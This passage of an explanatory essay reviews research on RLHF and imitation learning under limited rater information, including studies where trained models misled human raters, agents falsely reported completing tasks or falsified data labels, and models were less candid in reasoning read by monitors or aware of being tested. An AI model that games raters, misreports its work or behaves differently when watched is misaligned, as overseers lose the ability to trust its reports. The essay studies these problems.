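In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the baseline's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the APPS tests and the baseline's passed 58.3 percent. The rater recognized that the baseline's program was wrong, although it was closer to working.

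The trained programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on tests. And they contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Raters' confidence rose along with their errors. In question answering, more of them judged a wrong answer correct with 100 percent confidence. In programming, the increase was mostly at 75 percent confidence, perhaps because programmers are reluctant to say they are certain that code has no bugs.

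### Three minutes with the whole passage

A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A rater with three minutes could read perhaps a fifth of it. The rest can affect the rater's verdict only through the model's description of it.

The rater chooses which fifth of the document to read, but the model's argument influences that choice. If the model quotes a sentence from the third page, the rater will probably turn to that page. What the rater observes therefore depends partly on the model's output, and a model that quotes selectively uses up the rater's three minutes on passages that favour its answer.

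The programming raters, by contrast, could read a whole program in ten minutes and run it on any input, but they had to think of one that would break it. More time would help some of them. Others might not find the right test in an afternoon, and their problem is closer to a lack of competence than to a limited view. Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task and didn't compare raters of different ability, so their data can't separate these explanations.

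The time limits also had no part in training, because the 35 freelancers and 10 students judged finished models and no reward model learned from their verdicts. The people whose judgements trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The information available to the automatic stand-in, however, could push the policy towards persuasive wrong answers, and here the code mattered a great deal.

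### What the code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment but found faults they consider serious enough to explain much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). When they re-ran the question-answering training, the model gave the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The released baseline already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases. So they checked the code to see what each model received.

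During policy training, both the task-specific and the general reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the passage. The task-specific model had also learned from examples without the passage. Both models could therefore distinguish true claims about the story from false ones only by how the claims sounded. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the paper doesn't discuss the missing passage.

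The policy also received very little of the passage. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama-2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so its limit would have required some cutting, but far less than this. Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories. It classified 88.6 percent of the shortened stories in the training set, and 86.4 percent in the validation set, as lacking enough information to answer the question. To check its reliability, they also had GPT-4o answer the questions from the full text, and it answered 95 percent correctly on the training set and 92 percent on the validation set.

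These figures put a rough ceiling on the policy's accuracy. If it answered every settled question correctly and guessed at the rest, it would be right in 11.4 percent of cases plus half of 88.6 percent, or about 56 percent. Chandna and colleagues put the original model's accuracy at about 52 percent before RLHF and 50 percent after. Partial clues might raise the ceiling a little, but accuracy had almost no room to improve. The policy could still earn more reward by arguing better, and inventing a quotation carried no penalty when the reward model couldn't look it up.

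In the programming task, the experiment's code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which shortened roughly a third of them, and limited programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, since a longer program would be cut off and fail. This would be a more ordinary explanation for the unreadable programs than an attempt to get past raters. Chandna and colleagues would still be "somewhat surprised" if the limits accounted for most of the programming effect.

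### Running it again with the whole story

They then repaired one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B to get a long enough context. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and gave the reward model new instructions that included checking whether each quotation matched the story word for word. Both accuracy and reward rose over training, with accuracy going from 49 to 72 percent.

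Because several things had changed at once, another version of the experiment kept the new model and instructions but again left out or shortened the stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the story evidently makes a very large difference to whether RLHF teaches the model to answer correctly.

The same run, however, is a problem for the critique. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and they attribute the hacking in the original setup entirely to the two faults. But accuracy did not fall when both faults were restored, so the older model or the older instructions must have contributed to the original drop. The definition is also narrower than the original claim, which was that approval rises while correctness does not. A run in which reward rises and accuracy stays at chance would fit that claim, at least if approval means the reward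 model's score.

We don't know how raters would have judged these new models, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study and no other group appears to have done so. The repaired model still gets 28 percent of its answers wrong, and those answers might be more or less convincing than the baseline's wrong answers. A model's false positive rate can rise even as its accuracy improves.

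### The reply, and what remains

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defended the setup as a model organism, a system deliberately built to display a problem so that researchers can study it. They said that flawed reward models were part of the design, and that they had neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such. Leaving out the passage was meant to imitate real supervision, where people can't check a long article for every answer. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and among companies without the computing power for long texts.

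The argument about supervision has some merit. A rater who can't read the article rewards whatever sounds right, and a reward model without the passage is a simple version of that rater. It is an extreme version, though, because it couldn't check any quotations, whereas someone with three minutes can check at least one. According to Chandna and colleagues, the judges in the earlier debate study also lacked the full story, but they had a tool that verified quotations and could in some settings hear from an opposing debater.

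The argument doesn't cover text missing from the policy's own input. The worry about limited oversight is about a model that has relevant facts the rater lacks. Here the policy usually lacked the facts too but still had to choose an option, so much of what it learned was how to present guesses as if it had evidence for them.

The original paper also presented its setup as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasted it with studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, complained that later papers cite the result as a natural case of misalignment. The commenter had not read the original paper as a model-organism study and thought the researchers citing it hadn't either.

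The faults weaken some findings more than others. The flat accuracy in question answering is no longer much evidence about RLHF, because the policy could hardly have done better. The human measurements are still good, because they come from real people who had the passage in front of them. Those people accepted far more of the trained model's wrong answers. This is evidence of what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth, but much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces the same effect.

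The evidence is strongest for programming, partly because of a control experiment in the original paper's appendix. Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the ordinary training rewards. The comparison is harder to interpret for question answering, because the oracle reward depended only on the chosen answer and did not encourage better arguments. Raters often found those arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

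In programming, one reward required passing the two easiest tests and the other required passing all of them, so the two runs differed mainly in how much of the program's behaviour the reward measured. If the length limits applied to both, as seems likely, they can't explain why the version with fewer tests misled raters more. This is the paper's closest thing to a direct test of the theory, although it used ten raters and a reward that imitates human checking.

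The researchers also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance.

### Reports on work that nobody watched

Wen and colleagues' raters could see the passage or the program. But someone who gives an AI agent an hour of work often reads only its closing summary, and relies on the agent to report whether the tests ran or the search worked.

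Agents do make false claims in this position. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports many false statements that served the agent making them in the AI Village, a long-running community of AI agents in which 16 models had worked for dozens to hundreds of hours. It found no case in which an agent wrote in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so, and it avoids the word "lies" because the agents' intentions are unclear.

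OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports newer measurements comparing Astra, the company's flagship from September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One evaluation counts misleading statements at the end of coding tasks, including false claims to have completed an action, had access to a tool, verified a result or kept work running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. Another evaluation gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but without a working search tool. Sol did not disclose this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

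OpenAI picked the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and ran both evaluations without the instructions its products use to discourage it. The ratios therefore show that Astra is more honest than Sol under these conditions, but not how often a user will receive a false report.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff. Each model redid the final turn with simulated tools, and an automated monitor labelled the results. The monitor flagged 13.62 percent of Astra's turns for low-severity misbehaviour, compared with 19.46 percent of Sol's. This category covers more than false reporting, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical examples. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were also less common for Astra.

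Part of that improvement could come from how the monitor worked, because it judged the models by their written reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. When questioned after a falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or held back a correction. Apollo puts little weight on the low rates because it had only three days and Astra's reasoning mentioned being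 evaluated in about half of the samples at the highest setting.

Anthropic's models also seem to be becoming more honest. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, describes that model's honesty as considerably improved.

### What causes a false report

Restricted feedback would explain many of these cases. If a grader reads only the summary, "all tests pass" earns the same reward whether or not the agent ran any tests, and more than an admission that the test suite wouldn't start. The broken search tool fits this pattern too, since a confident answer looks better than an apology to anyone who doesn't know the search failed.

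Other causes would produce the same false reports. Language models learn from human writing, and people who write that they checked something have usually checked it. A model asked for a progress report may therefore write what a person in its position would write, even if training never rewarded the falsehood. Some invented details would be hard to explain any other way, such as an agent's claim that it spent an afternoon on a file it processed in seconds. The agent gains nothing from this claim and may look slow. An agent can also lose track of a long session and misreport it by mistake.

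The improvement from Sol to Astra doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI says it made changes throughout training, from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. The improvement would support the restricted-feedback explanation if better-informed graders caused it, but the published comparison can't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

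A developer could test whether restricted feedback is the cause by training two copies of an agent on the same tasks. Graders would see only the final report for one copy, and both the report and the tool log for the other. If restricted feedback is responsible, false reports should become more common in the first copy than in the second. Wen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their programming runs, with two tests in one and all of them in the other, but the outputs were programs and not an agent's account of its own work.

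## When the rater knows or sees more than the model

Extra information helps people who judge a model's answers, because they approve fewer wrong ones, but it can do harm when people write the answers themselves. Before RLHF, developers usually fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, which are example answers that annotators write for it to imitate. An annotator who can look things up writes answers that the model can't work out, and the model learns to produce such answers anyway.

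### Learning the average answer

Write x for what the model receives, z for what only the annotator has, and π_E(a | x, z) for the probability that the annotator gives answer a. Training on demonstrations adjusts the model to make the annotators' answers as probable as possible. With unlimited examples, the model ends up with

π(a | x) = the sum, over every possible z, of P(z | x) × π_E(a | x, z).

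This sum averages the annotators' answers over the possible values of z. The model can't respond to z, so the best it can do is match how often each answer follows x in the training data, and the sum gives those frequencies.

Suppose a user asks when a small-town bridge opened. Annotators looked up dates like this and wrote down a single year. A model that only vaguely associates the bridge with the 1930s learns to spread its answers over the decade, but it states each one as fact. The spread may be perfectly calibrated, with the model giving 1934 exactly as often as that year is right, but a user who sees one answer can't tell how uncertain that answer is. The model never answers "I don't know" because no annotator needed to write it.

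If a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 such questions and guesses on the other 400 with a 10 percent chance of being right, it gives 640 right answers and 360 confident errors. A model that answered "I don't know" to those 400 would give 600 right answers and no errors, but it would score lower on any test that counts only right answers.

When the answers are numbers, averaging them can produce an action no expert would take. Suppose an expert who can see round a bend steers left of an obstacle in half of the demonstrations and right of it in the other half. An imitator that can't see round the bend, and learns by minimising squared error, averages the two and steers straight at the obstacle.

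In *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, Gao (2021) attributed this kind of miscalibration to demonstrators who may know more than the model. Behaviour cloning means training on recorded demonstrations alone. Gao also described prompting GPT-3 as a form of behaviour cloning, since the model has in effect cloned all the demonstration-like text in its training data. If so, confident guesses can come from pretraining as well as fine-tuning, because the people who wrote that text often knew more than the model could infer.

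### Repeating the last action

In a task with many steps, an imitator can also infer what the expert knew from the expert's earlier actions. A driver waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. In a recording of 100 actions with one change from brake to throttle, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once. Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). When the policy drives by itself, the previous action is its own, so a copycat that is braking at a red light never pulls away.

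They expected the problem wherever an expert's actions change little from one moment to the next and the imitator can recover past actions from what it observes. Driving meets both conditions. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so developers add earlier frames, and those frames also reveal what the driver just did.

Wen, Lin and colleagues checked for this by training imitators on six simulated robot tasks, giving each the two latest observations. They measured how well a robot's nine preceding actions predict its next one. In all six tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and for the simulated humanoid the prediction error was nearly 40 times smaller. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn less reward. Some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

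Ordinary validation doesn't catch this. In earlier driving studies, adding past frames made imitators better at predicting held-out expert actions but worse at driving. The held-out recordings also contain the expert's past actions, so the shortcut works just as well on them.

The gap in information can be large. In the simulator experiments in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a scripted expert knew the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian. The learner received a 200-by-88-pixel image and no reading of its own speed. A copycat with this little information tends to brake late for a pedestrian, or not at all.

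Both groups tried to remove the shortcut using recordings alone. Wen, Lin and colleagues trained the network to discard information about the previous action unless the next action shares it. Chuang and colleagues had part of the network predict the change in action, which it can't do by copying the previous action. Both report better performance than plain behaviour cloning, but neither method lets the learner see the consequences of its own mistakes.

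### When interaction lets the learner catch up

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, explain why a learner trained only on recordings gets stuck, an effect they call latching. Their simplest example resembles a row of five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner has only a light that indicates after each pull, with some errors, whether that lever was correct.

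Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90 percent of the time and each wrong one 2.5 percent of the time. In the recordings, a pull is then evidence of 36 to 1 that the lever is the correct one rather than any particular other. The learner's own first pull is random, but a learner trained on recordings treats it as though the expert had made it. If the light is right 80 percent of the time, a signal that the pull was a mistake counts 4 to 1 against the lever. That still leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the lever over each of the others, or a probability of 69 percent. After a second pull of the same lever and a second bad signal, the probability rises to 95 percent.

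The correct calculation leaves out the factor of 36, because a random pull gives no information about which lever is correct. The probability then falls to about 6 percent after the first bad signal, and the learner tries another lever.

In simulations with five levers and 2,000 steps, the learner that used only recordings matched the expert at some settings and failed at others, and a slight change in settings could determine which happened. Where it failed, it kept pulling its first lever and was right a fifth of the time. The learner that accounted for having chosen its own actions matched the expert wherever the light carried any information.

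The general result concerns the average imitation gap, which is the expert's average reward per step minus the learner's. Swamy and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero over a long enough episode under these conditions:

- The history eventually reveals the hidden context, at least as far as it affects value.
- The learner can represent a policy that uses this history and eventually does as well as the expert.
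- The expert could recover from any mistake at a limited total cost, H.
- Training uses the learner's own behaviour. Either the expert labels the right action in situations the learner got itself into, or the learner adjusts until its own results match the expert's.

If the learner still makes errors of average size ε late in the episode, training with expert labels bounds the long-run gap by ε × H. For a learner trained only on recordings, the bound adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones made before the context was clear. Swamy and colleagues show that the loss is that large on some problems.

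Averaging over a long episode makes early mistakes negligible, which is reasonable when the mistake is pulling the wrong lever but not when a car hits someone in the first minute. If a wrong first pull ended the episode, later information would not help.

The theorem also fits factual questions poorly. The model has to answer in a single response, and nothing in the conversation reveals when the bridge opened. Interaction can't make the model match an annotator who looked it up, but it can teach the model what to do when it lacks the answer. An agent with a search tool is in a better position because it can look up the answer before responding.

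Latching may still play a part in long answers. Once a model invents a date in its first paragraph, the rest of the answer tends to build on it, because the people who wrote the dates in its training text usually had a reason to.

### Schulman's argument about fine-tuning

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to language models in a 2023 talk. The Decoder published a summary, and Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote out the argument at greater length. It goes roughly like this:

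1. Pre-training leaves a model with a store of facts, which Schulman pictured as a knowledge graph.
2. Fine-tuning mostly teaches the model how to use that store and adds few facts to it.
3. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer is in the store, the model learns to report what it has stored.
4. If an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the answer is missing, the model learns to answer without knowing. The label "Solo" is correct, but it still teaches the model to make things up.
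5. Annotators don't know what is in the store, so they can't avoid writing such examples.
6. The model itself can often estimate whether it knows an answer, at least for simple questions.
7. Reinforcement learning scores the answers that the model actually gives, so it can teach the model to answer when it knows and to express doubt when it doesn't.

The same problem arises when a larger model writes the demonstrations. A smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers has fewer facts to draw on, so Schulman predicted that it would learn to hallucinate more.

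Goldberg adds that, in the fourth step, the model might only memorise that the film is *Solo*, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Generalising is harmful, because the model then learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answer. This applies to questions the model must answer from memory. Demonstrations work well when the annotator and the model both have the text that contains the answer, as in summarisation.

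Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must" use reinforcement learning is too strong, because the fifth step need not hold. A developer can find out roughly what a model knows by asking it, then choose or rewrite the demonstrations accordingly.

One commenter on the post also objected that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, it may add the missing fact, as pre-training does, and then the example no longer teaches guessing. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which a model trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than the versions trained with RLHF. A third replied that the difference was small and appeared only in the largest model. Even so, the seventh step depends on raters who notice made-up answers.

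### Testing the argument

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, with varying example prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which happened for 36 percent of the questions. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

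The second step of the argument held up fairly well. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing all the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

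A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

If half of the training set consists of unknown facts, learning all of them should therefore lower accuracy by about 4 points. Gekhman and colleagues measured a drop from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

Schulman's argument doesn't quite predict this fall, though. It concerns questions the model can't answer, where a guess is usually wrong whether or not training encouraged it. A large fall in accuracy has to come from questions the model could have answered. When trained only on unknown facts, the model lost much of its ability to use what it knew. Its accuracy on the facts it had known best fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 passes.

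Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers that aren't based on its knowledge. Their evidence is that the damage spread to other kinds of question, so that training a model on the locations of places it doesn't know can hurt its answers about who founded a company. A competing explanation is that the model gives newly learned answers to questions they don't fit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Sun and colleagues from the same year, in which learning a new fact made the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. Researchers could compare the two explanations by checking how many of the new errors are answers from the fine-tuning set.

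In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested more directly what a model does when it lacks an answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, they were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, each model came closer to the spread of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions as the topic became less familiar.

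This is the average from the start of the section. When the question gives the model no information about the answer, the sum reduces to each answer's frequency among the training questions that the model also couldn't answer.

The same thing happened with open questions. A model trained to give the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar, whereas one trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often. Kang and colleagues also trained a third model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned them regardless of familiarity. That model said "I don't know" about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the labels have to depend on what the model knows.

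Missing knowledge doesn't explain every hallucination. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact, which ruled out one of them. When the models gave only a name, error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent across eight setups with GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many errors even when they correctly answered a separate question about the deciding fact.

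Another of their tests uses 500 everyday questions that need no special knowledge. In one question of this style, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The models got between 3.6 and 36.4 percent of the test questions wrong. Training a model to admit ignorance wouldn't fix these errors, because the model isn't missing any information.

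### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning can discourage guessing only if a guess earns less, on average, than an admission of ignorance. Suppose an approved answer earns +1, a rejected one −c and "I don't know" 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being right and the rater catches every error, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero when

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. With c = 3, the threshold is 75 percent.

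Now let the rater miss a share m of the errors. A wrong answer then earns +1 with probability m and −c otherwise, and the threshold falls to

p > (c/(1 + c) − m)/(1 − m).

| Cost of a rejected answer, c | Rater catches every error | Rater misses a quarter | Rater misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 87% | 80% |

If the penalty c is 1 and the rater misses half the errors, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0 and a right one gets 1, so guessing raises the model's expected reward even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. In the RLHF experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, raters approved up to 70.2 percent of the trained model's wrong answers. If raters like that supplied the reward, c would have to exceed about 2.4 before a guess with no chance of being right lost points on average.

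For the same reason, a rater who knows more than the model is useful here. A rater who has looked up the answer misses few errors, so m is close to zero. This extra knowledge makes annotators' judgements more reliable, even though it makes their demonstrations misleading.

The developer still has to decide how raters should score "I don't know". A rater with a reference answer might mark it wrong because it doesn't match. Abstaining then scores the same as an error, so guessing is always the better choice. Kang and colleagues tested this case by giving a model +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, a random guess among four options averaged −1.75, and the model guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, the model learned to abstain on them. The second scheme is equivalent to c = 1.5 in the formula, which gives a threshold of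 60 percent.

In standard RLHF, raters compare answers in pairs, so their preferences set c indirectly. Suppose they prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95 percent of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 73 percent of the time. With β = 1 in the choice formula, the first gap is about 2.9 points and the second about 1, which makes c about 0.34. The model should then answer whenever it is more than 25 percent likely to be right. Raters who find "I don't know" annoying can therefore encourage guessing even if they catch every error. Schulman mentioned the related weakness that a reward model trained on rankings gives little indication of how much better one answer is than another.

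Raising c also increases the penalty for right answers that raters mistakenly reject. If raters reject 10 percent of right answers and c is 9, an answer that is certain to be right earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average, so the model gains nothing by answering any question.

A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims has the same effect as a rater who misses errors. Kang and colleagues found that overestimating the reward for such claims was more harmful than underestimating it. They trained reward models to avoid overestimates, and the policies trained with those reward models wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries.

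### Teaching the model to say it does not know

Gekhman and colleagues also tried fixing the demonstrations directly. In a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". With the original answers, the model at its early stopping point got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. With the new labels, it got 36.3% right and 22.4% wrong, and said that it didn't know the other 41.3%.

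The model lost 67 right answers and avoided 346 errors, which is a good trade if avoiding an error is worth more than about a fifth as much as a right answer. With longer training, accuracy on the questions the model answered also no longer fell. It stayed at 61.8 percent, though the model answered slightly fewer questions.

The labels fit only the model they were made for. Goldberg warns that a model trained on another model's answers may learn to refuse questions it could have answered. The labels probably also go out of date if later training changes what the model knows. Making them takes many attempts, 170 per question and more than 15 million for the full dataset. Long answers are even harder to label, because one paragraph can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't.

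Reinforcement learning avoids the need to label what the model knows, but it can only reward "I don't know" if the model sometimes says it. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some demonstrations of "I don't know", then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to say it. Schulman proposed the same approach. The model may still learn to say it too often, because that is an easy way to avoid penalties.

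A developer can instead drop the unknown facts from the demonstrations. In the PaLM 2 experiments, this protected the model from the damage of long training without lowering its best accuracy. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 also kept their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pre-training. But filtering also removes the questions that could have taught the model to express doubt.

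Filtering too strictly can also lower accuracy. A model trained only on facts it had always got right reached 40.5 percent accuracy, compared with 43.6 percent for one trained on facts it had got right only some of the time. Training on the less certain facts seems to teach the model to retrieve knowledge it recalls unreliably.

### Giving the model and the annotator the same information

Developers can also remove z. If an annotator answers from a web page, the developer can put the page in the model's input, and the example then teaches the model to take the answer from the page instead of inventing it. If the page is left out, the annotator's extra information does harm. Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a pre-trained model either on its own text or on text from a version of it that could retrieve documents. The text written with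 documents made the fine-tuned model less factual, probably because it contained facts the model didn't have.

Image captions raise the same choice. Suppose an annotator zooms in on a photograph and names the restaurant on a distant sign, but the model receives a smaller copy in which the sign is a blur. The caption is correct, but it trains the model to name restaurants whose signs it can't read. The developer can give the model the larger image or show the smaller one to annotators, who would then write "a restaurant with a red sign". A test that withholds the image would catch only the more basic problem of captions that hardly depend on it.

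Showing annotators less makes them less worth imitating. A driving expert limited to a 200-by-88-pixel image would also brake late for some pedestrians, and the learner would copy those mistakes. Annotators can also still use what they remember. One who recognises the restaurant from a holiday can name it even from the blurred copy.

Giving the model more input avoids these losses, but that input must also be available after training. A model trained only on demonstrations that include the right page learns how to use a source but not what to do when the source is missing. Some training examples should therefore omit the page or supply an irrelevant one, with an answer that says so.

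## When rater and model represent the same input differently

An annotator and a model given the same page or photograph may still pick out different things in it. Suppose two people watch the same video of a simulated delivery robot crossing a courtyard. One has noticed a gap in the wall and sees the robot take a shortcut. The other thinks the wall is solid and reports a bug in the simulation.

An observer's representation is the set of distinctions they draw within an input. Here φ_H(x) is the way a person represents input x, and φ_R(x) is the way a robot or model does. If φ_H is the same for two inputs, the person can't value them differently, however much they differ on the screen. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2023) points out that a person's feedback depends on φ_H, but the robot interprets it as if it depended on φ_R. The robot can then learn the wrong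 reward even when the feedback is honest and careful.

If the rater overlooks something that the model takes into account, the model may infer a preference the rater doesn't have. The model may also be unable to represent the right reward if it lacks a distinction that the rater cares about.

### An overlooked gap

Suppose a wall separates someone from a café. They could reach it in 4 steps through a gap in the wall or in 10 steps round the end, and they lose 1 point per step. They haven't noticed the gap, so they go round. A learner that assumes they know about the gap has to find another explanation for the six extra steps.

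Suppose the learner considers only two possibilities: the person doesn't mind the gap, or they dislike it as much as 10 extra steps. With β = 1 in the usual choice formula, the person takes the detour with probability σ(−6), or about 0.25 percent, if they don't mind the gap, and σ(4), or about 98 percent, if they dislike it. The detour is nearly 400 times as likely in the second case. Even if the learner starts out thinking there is only a 1 percent chance that the person dislikes the gap, seeing one detour raises that to 80 percent, and seeing a second raises it to more than 99.9 percent.

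A robot that fetches this person's coffee using the learned reward will also go round the wall, wasting six steps per trip. Observing more of the person's walks won't expose the mistake, since the learned reward predicts them correctly.

Now suppose the learner also allows a 20 percent chance that the person overlooked the gap. Someone who overlooked it takes the detour whether or not they dislike gaps. After one detour, the learner puts the probability that they overlooked it at about 95 percent and the probability that they dislike gaps at only about 5 percent. Further detours hardly change these numbers. Pointing out the gap and watching the next trip would be much more informative.

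### Inferring what the person had in mind

The person's picture of a solid wall is their construal of the courtyard. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) presents a model called value-guided construal, in which people form a simplified picture of a task and then plan within it. Attention is limited, so a detail belongs in the picture only if it improves the plan enough to be worth attending to.

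Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a way to build a partial picture of a scene during planning. In their model, the path being imagined guides where to look, and the search adds objects that seem relevant. The model makes useful predictions with only a small subset of the objects. If raters work this way, they may never notice an object away from the route they imagined, and the agent they are judging may take a different route.

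Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, applied value-guided construal to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour. The standard method assumes that people plan with the true dynamics T, meaning the actual results of each action. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward R together with the dynamics the person had in mind, T̃:

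P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

The learner in the courtyard did the same calculation when it allowed for an overlooked gap.

They tested the method on three grid mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow one. The mazes contained three-by-three blocks, some with lighter blue notches that a walker could pass through. Simulated walkers either understood the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink goal or the yellow one. The learners saw each of the four types of walker take one path through each maze.

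The difficult case was a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches. This walker reached the pink goal in one maze and settled for yellow in the other two, where pink seemed closed off. A learner that inferred only the reward had high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while a learner that inferred both the reward and the construal correctly identified pink. When walkers understood the notches, the two learners did about equally well.

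Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised they could pass through notches, and whether they preferred pink. In the difficult case, 70 percent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three cases. People's answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and at 0.76 with the reward-only learner's. Both correlations are imprecise because each uses only four data points.

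The instructions also gave participants a lot of help by explaining that notches are hard to see, that a walker might not be paying attention to them, and that a goal could therefore seem inaccessible. The study shows that most people can reason about someone else's construal when told that it matters, but it doesn't show how often they would think of it unprompted.

### How much a wrong construal can cost

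Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the performance gap, meaning the value lost on the real task by a learner that ignores the construal:

gap ≤ γ × R_max/(1 − γ)² × D.

γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and R_max is the size of the largest reward. D is the largest mismatch between T and T̃ for any action in any situation, where the mismatch is the sum of the differences between the true and imagined probabilities of each result.

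Someone who mistakes a gap for solid wall expects to stay put when they would move through, so D is 2, its highest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 180. But total reward in such a task lies between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. The formula therefore shows only that the loss could be large. At this discount factor, it is informative only if D is below about 0.22, and overlooking a single gap raises D above that. The maze simulations are better evidence that ignoring a construal does harm.

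Applying the method outside a maze is difficult because the learner needs a list of things people might overlook. Rane and colleagues specified the two possible construals in advance, and they accept that this wouldn't be enough in real settings. But a learner that allows for every possible oversight can explain almost any choice as a mistake, which makes the choice very weak evidence of what the person wants.

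### When no available reward fits

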